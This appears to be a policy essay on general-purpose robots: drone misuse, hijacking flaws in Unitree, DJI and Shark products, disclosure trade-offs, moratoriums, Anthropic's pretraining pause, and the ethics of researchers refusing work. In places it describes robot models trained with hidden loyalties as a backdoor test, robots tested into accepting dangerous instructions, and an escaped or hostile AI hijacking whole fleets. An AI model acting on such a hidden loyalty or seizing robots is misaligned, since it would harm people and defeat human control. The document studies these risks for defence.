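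Researchers can already test whether robots could reliably refuse an unlawful order. One team could train a robot model with a hidden loyalty to a particular person, and a second team could try to find that loyalty without being told who the person is. If the second team usually succeeded, buying from several audited suppliers would be a serious protection. If it repeatedly failed, an army couldn't know whose orders its robots would follow.

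The link between usefulness and political rights is much harder to test. Oil states are an imperfect comparison, and a direct test would require a country that no longer needed most of its people. By the time the result was clear, those people might have no way to reverse it.

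## How easily robots are misused or hijacked, and what publication changes

Anyone who wants to build millions of robots needs factories and tens of thousands of workers. A hijacker needs neither, because other people have already bought the robots. Hijacking is one of three ways in which a robot can do harm that its makers never wanted, and each calls for a different remedy:

- An owner misuses the robot. Better security doesn't help, because the owner is the person it lets in.
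- An outsider hijacks the robot. Here better security is the main defence.
- The robot's AI acts wrongly by itself. Preventing this takes a better model, or physical limits that still work when the model fails.

### What armed groups have done with drones

Drones have by far the longest record of misuse. In *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, Haugstvedt (2024) found 1,122 attacks with armed drones by militias, terrorist groups, drug cartels and other non-state groups between 2006 and 2023. More than nine in ten were in the Middle East and North Africa, and about half reached their target. Haugstvedt found death counts for 623 of the attacks, which together killed 494 people. Two attacks that also involved missiles account for at least 200 of those deaths, and the rest killed about one person for every two attacks.

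The practice is still spreading. ACLED (2025), which tracks armed conflict worldwide, counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in attacks over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Governments have misused small drones too. European Security & Defence (2025) describes how the Syrian regime, with help from Russian advisers, used them against opposition forces and their civilian supporters.

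It is much harder to tell how much open research contributed. Righetti and Boulanin call the falling price of commercial drones the main cause, but add that 3D printing, free software and free designs made drones easier to build and modify. Ukrainian companies, for example, build attack drones that run Betaflight, a free flight-control program.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones that used ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with hobbyists. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that the drones were probably adapted from cheap commercial models, and that ArduPilot let them stay on course autonomously. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, had launched it from a basement 18 years earlier, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.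 Many people wouldn't call Ukraine's attack misuse, but it shows that unexpected uses can appear long after a release.

Ukraine has a drone industry and could presumably have written its own autopilot. A small militia would find that harder, so free software probably makes more difference to weak groups than to strong ones. But weak groups can also buy finished drones with flight software already installed. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, notes that terrorist groups distribute their own detailed manuals, which limits on academic publishing would not affect.

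According to Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf*, military-grade drones had reached only three non-state groups, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all of which Iran sponsors. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% of the attacks that Haugstvedt counted. Open software may also have helped them, but they didn't depend on it the way a group without a sponsor might.

Cheap hardware therefore seems to explain most of the spread, and open software seems to make improvised drones more capable. Nobody can quantify either effect, because Haugstvedt's figures cover the attackers, targets and results but not the software.

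The balance could be different for general-purpose robots. Steady flight is a solved problem, but robots still mostly lack the ability to do unfamiliar jobs. Someone who wants to misuse a humanoid they already own may need only a good enough model, which published weights would supply.

### RAND's hijacking scenario

RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* considers hijackers of very different strengths. A lone criminal might use a stranger's robot to stalk or assault someone without being there. An organised group might carry out a series of anonymous attacks. The strongest hijackers, such as a hostile state or an AI that has escaped human control, might find one flaw that many robots share and use it to take them all over.

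RAND's example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked machines damage the area's fuel stores while others block the roads and railways so help can't get through. About a million people live or work close enough to be in danger, and the United States loses the use of a third of its container shipping capacity. Repairs are slow, partly because robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to do the repairs.

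The researchers don't estimate how likely this is. Their example involves robots, drones, driverless vehicles and locomotives, which are unlikely to run the same software, so an attacker would have to break into several systems and keep each break-in secret until the attack. A single flaw in a popular household robot is a more modest assumption, and it could still give an attacker control of machines with hands in a great many homes.

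### Flaws in robots already on sale

Nobody appears to have used a hijacked fleet to hurt people. But security researchers have repeatedly found flaws that would have let them control other people's robots, and the Chinese maker Unitree has the best-documented history of such flaws.

In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that buyers didn't know about. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), outsiders could see where the dogs were, watch through their cameras and take full control of some of them. CyberInsider reports that the researchers identified 1,919 dogs that had connected to the service. Dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point. Unitree shut the service down, said that hackers had obtained its key illegally, and called such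 services common in the industry. Makris couldn't tell whether the company had meant to spy on its customers or had just been careless.

That September the same two researchers disclosed a flaw in four newer Unitree models, two of them humanoids. The flaw gave a nearby attacker complete control of a robot, which could then have taken over others within range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knows. *CVE-2025-35027*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that all four models share firmware, the software built into a device. This is a small-scale example of the shared flaw RAND describes, though neither source counts the robots affected.

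Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree about the problem in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they made the problem public, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

Unitree handled the next case much better. In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published flaws that allowed someone nearby to take full control of the company's G1 humanoid. Again one robot could pass the attack to another, but Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree repaired its cloud service within about two months of being told about the problem and paid Laflamme a reward.

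The robot's own software took longer to fix. When the flaws became public, nobody had verified a repaired version, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree released an update on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

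Larger fleets have had similar problems. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an engineer who wanted to steer a new DJI vacuum cleaner with a games controller and found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras and listened through their microphones, but he reported the flaw instead. DJI fixed it and promised him $30,000, according to *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (DroneDJ, 2026).

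Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Shark vacuums that the manufacturer has since fixed. The researcher who found it saw about 674,000 machines on the network that appeared to have the affected feature, but he took control of only one, which he owned. Spain's cybersecurity agency reports no fix for three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. One of those flaws could let an attacker lock out the legitimate operator.

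Unitree's long list of known security flaws doesn't prove that its robots are less secure than others. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A maker whose robots are hard for outsiders to buy may have no reported flaws only because nobody has tested them.

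### When the AI is at fault

A perfectly secure robot can still do harm if its model makes a bad decision. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports tests that led AI-controlled robots to accept dangerous instructions. A model can also misjudge an innocent request. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. So a robot can't refuse every request to pour, as a chatbot can refuse every request for bomb-making instructions.

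Barez therefore wants protections that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms can't enter. These would also help against misuse and hijacking if an attacker couldn't turn them off. Laflamme warned that someone in control of a G1 could disable its collision detection, so these protections should be separate from the computer that a hijacker would take over.

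### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a robot's security flaw tells attackers about it, but also warns owners and embarrasses the maker into acting. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* argues that this pressure speeds up repairs, leaving attackers less time to exploit the flaw. The company sells robot security, so it gains if makers worry more about flaws.

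Unitree's history gives this argument some support. A researcher pointed out the Go1 problem on social media in December 2023, and Unitree took more than a year to withdraw the access key, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*. But it acted within two days of receiving a formal report, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894*. In 2025, four months of private contact achieved little, but within nine days of publication Unitree publicly promised fixes. In 2026, however, a private report was enough to make Unitree repair the cloud service. Three cases from one company can't establish a rule, but they suggest that researchers should tell the maker first and publish if it doesn't respond.

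The usual argument for keeping security flaws secret is stronger for robots than for ordinary software, because robots are harder to fix. A browser can update itself overnight, but a robot may miss an update because it is in storage, its owner never installs the update, or its maker has gone out of business. The American ban on foreign-made robots may eventually stop some updates too. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of publicly known flaws on December 2, 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 49.8% of the database's 255 robot flaws had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software, though some of the other robot flaws may have unrecorded fixes. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

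A simple calculation shows when publishing is still worthwhile. Suppose *N* robots have the same flaw, which the maker will repair only under public pressure. Let *s* be the fraction of robots that never get the repair, and *q* the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw without help.

- If someone publishes the flaw, *s* × *N* robots stay exposed, and attackers know about them.
- If nobody does, all *N* stay exposed, but attackers learn of the flaw only with probability *q*, so the average number at risk is *q* × *N*.

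Publishing a flaw leaves fewer robots at risk on average when the chance that an attacker would find it anyway is greater than the share of robots that never get the repair. If a fifth of 100,000 robots never get the repair, publishing leaves 20,000 exposed. Silence is better only if the chance of an attacker finding the flaw is below 20%.

The comparison leaves out the dangerous weeks between publication and repair, which researchers can shorten by waiting to publish until an update is ready. It also treats the certain exposure of 20,000 robots as no worse than a one-in-five chance of exposing 100,000. That may be fair for burglary or spying, but probably not for an attack like the one RAND describes, because the authorities might be able to contain 20,000 hijacked robots but not 100,000. People who fear a mass hijacking therefore have an extra reason to want flaws published and repaired,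 even though publication may help petty criminals.

AI is probably raising *q*. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), an AI system found 38 flaws in three consumer robots, including a lawnmower and a powered exoskeleton, and the researchers rated 16 of them critical. One flaw affected every robot from the lawnmower's maker. IOActive (2026), a security company that contributed to the research, says the specialised knowledge needed to attack robots is no longer a barrier. If so, a maker that relies on flaws going unnoticed is taking a bigger risk every year.

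Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's Claude models recently found more than a hundred flaws in one part of the Linux operating system, and its maintainers are fixing them. Robot makers get the same benefit only if they can deliver software fixes as fast as AI finds flaws.

How much publication helps defenders therefore depends on what someone publishes:

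| What becomes public | What defenders can do | What stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a company's servers | Repair it once for every robot | Very little |
| A flaw in the robot's own software | Send owners an update | Robots that never get the update |
| The weights of a capable model | Study its faults and improve later versions | Every copy that people have already made |

The DJI and Shark flaws belong in the first row. Hosted services are easier to repair because owners don't have to install anything, as was the case for owners of Shark robots, but they also create a single point from which someone could command every robot at once.

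Unlike the danger from a security flaw, the danger from model weights can't be removed with an update, because it comes from the model working properly. The ways of limiting a release that Righetti and Boulanin describe make more sense for weights than for security flaws, because keeping a flaw secret mostly protects the maker.

Advocates of openness are largely right about disclosing flaws, but advocates of secrecy have a better case for withholding the weights of the most capable models. That case doesn't justify a company hiding a remote-access service like the one in the Go1, which owners couldn't turn off because they didn't know it existed.

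### Is hijacking a minor problem?

The veteran roboticist who would leave hijacking to security specialists also thinks the danger is too small to worry about, because many companies deliberately build robots for war and repression.

So far, armed groups have carried out more than a thousand attacks with drones they controlled, while most known robot hijackings have been demonstrations by researchers on their own machines. RAND's paper leaves out robots that an enemy builds and sends to war, so it doesn't claim that hijacking is the greater danger.

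But the record comes from a world with few capable robots to hijack. Someone who takes over a robot vacuum cleaner can spy on a family but can't use it to lift anything. The same kind of flaw would be far more serious in a robot that helps people out of the bath, because it can lift a person, and the number of such robots could grow quickly. Hijacking also gives power to people other than the governments that can pay for an army of military robots. A small group could control a hijacked fleet for a day even if it couldn't have afforded a hundredth of it.

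Military and civilian robots are less separate than the reply assumes, because a force that buys commercial robots also acquires their weaknesses. IEEE Spectrum reported that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the Unitree models with the September 2025 flaw. Makris says they ignored a warning.

The other part of the reply, that hijacking calls for security research rather than a halt, is more persuasive. Most of the flaws researchers have described were ordinary mistakes that a competent company could have avoided, and Unitree's better response in 2026 shows that makers can improve. A halt to research wouldn't repair any robot already in use. It would limit how many more robots people buy, but a government could do that more directly by barring a company from selling large numbers of robots until it can reliably update them all.

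Security research has limits, though. Makris says there will never be a completely secure system, and RAND's scenario requires only one successful attack. Security also can't protect against a maker that sends its own robots a harmful update, or a government that orders it to, because the update would arrive through the maker's authorised channel. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, worries that a hostile superintelligence could take over every Unitree robot in the world, and defences that work against human hackers might not stop it.

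### Incident data that would settle the matter

The record of real misuse that Righetti and Boulanin want could build on registers of AI incidents, which already include robots. One entry is the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). The Robotic Hacking Community's database is useful for a different purpose because it covers flaws, which may do no harm if nobody exploits them.

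To learn how publication affects misuse, investigators would need to record which software an attacker's robot ran, where it came from, and what the attacker could have used instead. If most attackers relied on the software that came with a commercial robot, limits on open research would achieve little. The case for restricting releases would be much stronger if attacks increased soon after a particular release and the attackers' robots were running the released software.

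For hijacking, it would be most useful to know whether each real attack used an already published flaw. If most attackers exploited published flaws in robots that never got an update, researchers should withhold details for longer and regulators should make companies recall robots they can't repair. If attackers mostly found the flaws themselves, withholding details protected very few people. Makers could also publish what share of their robots have each security update a month and a year after its release, which would directly measure *s*.

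Researchers could test whether hijacking is a minor problem by comparing the injuries it causes per 100,000 robots with those from deliberate misuse, and tracking how both rates change as robots become more capable. A low rate of hijacking injuries would be reassuring about everyday crime but not about a rare mass attack, for which near misses would be better evidence. Robot makers would have to share their logs, because owners may mistake a hijacking for an ordinary fault.

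## Would a halt hold, and does one researcher's refusal matter?

Someone can accept the whole case for a halt and still think it pointless to call for one, because others would continue the research. People raise this objection to treaties, to companies pausing alone, and to engineers turning down jobs. It is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

### Writing and checking a moratorium

A moratorium on general-purpose robots needs a definition that an inspector can apply. If lawmakers defined the robots by their bodies, for example as machines that both move around and handle objects, a maker could sell a wheeled base and a pair of arms separately and let customers bolt them together. Lawmakers could instead use a test of ability, such as how many unfamiliar chores a robot finishes in a strange house, but makers would then want low scores and could easily design their robots to fail.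 A cap on the number of robots would be the simplest rule to check, but it would let research continue.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, RAND's researchers expect even law-abiding makers to design robots that comply with a ban's wording but defeat its purpose. They also doubt that the people affected would agree a ban was needed, and they think it might be hard to inspect so many machines.

Sampling would solve part of the scale problem. Suppose 1% of a country's robots run forbidden software. Inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the country has 50,000 robots or 50 million. If only one robot in 10,000 breaks the rule, they have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. The political argument for a halt is about enormous fleets, so sampling would find the violations that matter most to it. But inspectors would need access to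 private homes and barracks, and an owner could install the software the day after they left.

They could also watch the supply chain, where some stages are much easier to see than others.

| Stage | What inspectors could see | How someone could avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly | Large factories with thousands of staff | Describe the product as a specialised robot |
| Reducers and motors | Orders far above a buyer's declared needs | Buy them for factory arms, which use similar parts |
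| Onboard computers | Sales by a small number of chip makers | Run the model in a data centre |
| Training data | Rooms full of people steering robots | Use simulation or ordinary video |
| Code and model weights | Almost nothing | Copy the files |

A halt on mass production would be much easier to verify than a halt on research, because the giant factories that Denain and Rivière describe would be visible to satellites. A country could still obey a production halt while privately improving its models, then convert its car plants to robot production in under a year. But other governments would see the construction, and building a fleet of many millions would take years longer, so they would have some time to respond.

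Enforcement is easier within a country than between countries. A government can refuse to license robots, fine their makers and stop imports, as the United States already does with new foreign-made models. Nobody can fine China or the United States, though other countries could refuse to sell parts to a state that broke the agreement. That threat would work better against small countries than against China, which makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, a part most robot motors need.

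### Earlier attempts to stop research

Scientists and governments have tried to stop risky work before, with very different results.

| Attempt | What stopped | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | About seven months | Scientists complied, then resumed under safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US government money for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | Just over three years | Funding resumed with case-by-case review |
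| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nothing that anyone could yet complete | Open-ended | Nobody has made one |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2014 | Nothing | Not applicable | Governments agreed to two more years of talks |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins, antibiotic resistance, or genes from cancer-causing and other animal viruses. No law backed the request, but researchers appear to have complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on the same principle in 1976.

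That pause was easy to keep. Few laboratories had the techniques, most of them relied on public money, and their scientists could do other experiments while they waited. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, so no company had to turn away customers. Robot makers, by contrast, already have factories, investors and orders.

The American pause on gain-of-function research depended less on researchers' goodwill. In October 2014 the government stopped funding work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. The pause halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exceptions. It held because the government only had to stop paying, but that also meant it didn't bind private or foreign laboratories. A similar order could stop robot research at American universities, but Figure would continue with its investors' money, and the Chinese company Unitree would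 be unaffected.

The call not to make mirror bacteria is more recent. Many of life's molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things mostly use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how 38 scientists raised the alarm and researchers in other countries took up the subject. Some of the scientists who expect such organisms to become possible want to ban or heavily restrict the research, according to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

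Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Nobody has yet had to give up a working project, so the call for a halt remains largely untested. But Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that prevention is proving harder than the near-agreement among experts suggests. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide how far to take useful research before stopping.

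Robots that can build more robots are in a similar position to mirror bacteria, because each step towards them, such as fitting a motor, would be useful in an ordinary factory. But unlike a mirror bacterium, which hardly anyone would profit from, these robots would give a company that had them a huge advantage over its competitors.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, show how a halt can fail when powerful states want the technology. The talks take place under a United Nations convention ratified by 128 countries, any of which can block a decision. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference ended with agreement only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to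 Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was dropped during the last night.

The target date for this instrument is 2028. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write a treaty without the countries that object. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, and most countries joined, though Russia, China and the United States did not. If China and the United States also stayed out of a treaty on general-purpose robots, it would cover almost none of the makers.

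In 1927 the Bishop of Ripon suggested closing laboratories for ten years so that society could catch up with science. Prindle Institute's *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* reports that many people in the 1920s and 1930s wanted moratoriums because they feared new technology would destroy jobs and widen inequality. None happened, and the fear faded only when the Second World War created full employment.

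The two pauses that held were temporary and narrow, and a small profession or a single funder could carry them out. A halt to all general-purpose robot research would be much broader and would require its participants to give up far more. A ban limited to factories where robots build robots without human workers would have a better chance of holding, because no company depends on such a factory yet and inspectors could check compliance by counting the workers.

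### China and the United States

If only one of these countries stopped, the effect would depend on which. An American halt would remove the best models for controlling robots but only a few per cent of humanoid production. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so Chinese developers might close that gap in about a year. A Chinese halt would remove most of the production, which Western countries would be slow to replace. It would therefore do more to delay the very large fleets that some people fear.

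Neither the United States nor China shows any sign of wanting a halt. RAND researchers cite a US congressional commission's finding that China treats humanoid robots as a key area of technological competition, and they suggest that the United States defend its own robot industry. The American ban on foreign-made robots already favours domestic factories.

Supporters of the political argument for a moratorium fear that robots will let rulers govern without anyone's consent, but a moratorium needs the signatures of those same rulers. A government that worries about mutinous soldiers has a reason to want robots. It might still sign because it feared a rival's robots more than it valued its own, or because it expected mass unemployment to cause unrest. Members of a democratic legislature have a further reason to sign, since they could lose their own power to whoever controlled the machines.

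Fear of a rival's weapon did not produce an agreement in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio blames the failure of that offer on a race that neither side would leave first. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections while only the United States had the bomb, and it didn't trust the Americans to give theirs up. The terms of a deal on robots could be somewhat better because China is ahead in production and the United States is ahead in models. China could limit production in exchange for American limits on models. But China would have much more trouble verifying the American limits than the United States would have verifying China's, because factories can be counted from above.

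Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The United States has little robot hardware production to give up, so an equivalent offer on robots would be easy to make in hardware but would also be a weak signal.

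### When one company pauses

A company that stops alone can expect its competitors to keep going. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees in July, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. Four months later, one company tried a limited pause. It applied to AI models rather than robots, but it is the best recent evidence of what such a pause can do.

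On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the main paragraph. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

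Lifland reports a much smaller effect on the field. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, at most about 7% of its length, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is shorter than the delay mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company will have better methods when pretraining begins in January than it had in November.

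Another measure in the same essay has a larger effect in the forecasters' model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future models, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland estimates the effect on two earlier milestones.

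| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The waits add up because they apply to one model after another, but research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also says the uncertainty is high.

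These numbers measure only part of what Amodei wants. If six weeks of work keeps thieves from stealing the weights, the pause has succeeded even if it does not delay dangerous capabilities at all. Amodei also hopes to influence competitors through his "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Examples from the other companies would make this account more convincing, since Amodei is describing his own company's influence.

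Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be made safe. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei's new essay continues one from September in which he called for a slowdown.

A pause by one developer can delay the best available technology by at most that developer's lead over its closest competitor. Figure has shipped so few robots that closing for six months would hardly change worldwide supply. But if it alone knew how to make a robot work in a stranger's home, a six-month pause might matter a good deal. A pause would also give Figure time to find faults in its own robots, which would help its customers regardless of what other developers did.

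### George the chemist

An engineer has even less control over the field than a company does. When the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", according to the Prindle Institute. The British philosopher Bernard Williams had examined that excuse in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973).

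Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the whole family. An older colleague can get him a well-paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but points out that refusing won't close the laboratory. He also knows that the job would go to another chemist, who has no scruples and would push the research forward with more enthusiasm.

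A utilitarian, who judges an act by its total consequences, seems bound to tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams objects that this treats George's opposition to the weapons as just another preference to add to the total, when it is a commitment he has built his life around. Williams sees it as an attack on George's integrity to expect him to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences. On this view, each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves.

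Williams thought consequences could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, but a traveller called Jim can save 19 of them by shooting one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot. So George's case shows that consequences may not settle whether a roboticist should refuse the work, but it doesn't establish how bad the consequences of refusing must be to outweigh integrity.

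A roboticist's position is also less clear than George's. George's laboratory exists to make weapons, whereas a robot company may mostly help care homes. Unlike George, a real engineer also has to guess who would replace them.

### How much a refusal takes away

If an engineer refuses a job and the company hires someone who does 95% as much, the company loses 5% of what the engineer would have contributed. In general, the loss is (1 − *r*) × *c*, where *c* is what the engineer would have contributed and *r* is the fraction of it that the replacement provides. If the engineer would have done 1% of a five-year project, refusing removes 0.05% of it, or a little less than a day's progress. In George's case *r* is greater than one, so his refusal speeds the work up.

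This calculation follows only one vacancy, but the replacement usually leaves another job, perhaps at another robot company. Suppose the first engineer would have done 100 units of work. The replacement does 95, but was doing 90 for a competitor, which then hires a newcomer who does 80. Together, the two companies now produce 175 units instead of 190. The first company has lost 5% of the engineer's contribution, but the field has lost 15%. The loss is larger if newcomers are hard to find.

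A researcher's refusal matters more when their skills are scarce. Thousands of programmers can write a robot's scheduling software, but far fewer people can design a hand that works reliably or train a robot foundation model. Each refusal also increases the effect of the next, because it leaves fewer good replacements. The first specialist to leave might be replaced by someone who contributes 95% as much, but if a hundred left, the last replacements might contribute only half as much.

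AI may be weakening this reply. If a general model can do much of an engineer's work, the company can replace that much of it without hiring anyone. A person whose influence comes mainly from a rare skill may have more influence now than in a few years.

### Complicity and example

Many people think that a refusal can be right even if it changes nothing. A hired killer is still a murderer even if he knows that someone else would take the contract. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager can notice the effect of any one bandit, but together the bandits leave every villager without lunch. If robots slowly remove people's bargaining power, each engineer's share in the harm might be just as hard to notice.

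Both examples start from an act that is clearly wrong. An engineer who thinks robots will probably do more good than harm can accept the judgment about the beans and still work on them. Complicity is a reason to refuse only for someone who already thinks the project is wrong, or that the risk of it becoming wrong is too high.

A public refusal can also persuade other people to refuse. If each refusal prompts an average of *m* others, and *m* is less than one, a single refusal eventually leads to an average of 1 / (1 − *m*) refusals, counting itself. Nobody has measured *m* for roboticists. If one in five refusals persuades one colleague (*m* = 0.2), the total is only 1.25, while an *m* of 0.8 would bring it to five.

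The physicist Joseph Rotblat is perhaps the best example of someone whose refusal mattered later, though most of his influence came from the decades of work after he resigned. He left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany wasn't close to an atomic bomb. His departure didn't visibly delay the American one. But in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

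### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Bengio asked researchers to make a similar choice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The appeal is about companies that build the most advanced AI models and does not discuss robots.

Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay at the companies, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. But he thinks safety work inside them isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must get ahead of China, and each company's claim that it must win because only it can be trusted. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their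 own work as safe as possible.

Replaceability is a bigger problem for this appeal than for an ordinary refusal. Scarcity makes an engineer's refusal more effective, but if safety researchers are scarce, a company can't easily replace one who leaves, so its models may become less safe. Bengio's advice makes sense if the researcher could achieve more outside, or if safety work inside mainly helps the company go faster. He has an interest in the first of these, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he says that it and similar groups need people.

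Joe Benton had already made such a move. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and explains Benton's decision to join the independent evaluator METR. Coxon's resignation came later, so it didn't cause Benton's, but Benton says it was a reason to speak publicly sooner.

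Robot companies employ safety staff too, and the lawsuit against Figure can support either staying or leaving. If Robert Gruendel's allegations are true, executives overruled the head of product safety, as Bengio would expect. But the public heard those allegations only because Gruendel had worked inside the company. An engineer who makes robots more capable and has come to think the work is wrong gives up little by leaving, but someone who measures how hard the robots grip should first find out who would take over that job.

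## How to weigh the benefits against a chance of disaster

An engineer deciding whether to leave a robot company and a legislature deciding whether to order a halt both need to know how large a chance of disaster the benefits can justify. A participant in an online discussion about general-purpose robots illustrated the problem with a button that has a 95% chance of making people happier by some percentage and a 5% chance of bringing untold horror or the end of the world. The participant asked how much happier people would have to become before anyone should press it.

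The usual method is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the gain is *G* and the loss is *L*, pressing the button is worthwhile when 0.95 × *G* is greater than 0.05 × *L*, so the loss must be less than 19 times the gain. If the chance of ruin were 1%, the limit would be 99 times the gain.

If ruin costs people everything good in their lives, the button has to make them at least 5.3% happier (100 ÷ 19) to be worth pressing. If ruin means a permanent tyranny in which life is as bad as it is now good, the loss and the required gain both double. Machines that could do most of the world's physical work might well meet either requirement, so someone who trusts this method might press the button. But the choice it presents is between having robots now and never having them, and most supporters of a halt would accept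 robots later.

### The price of a five-year delay

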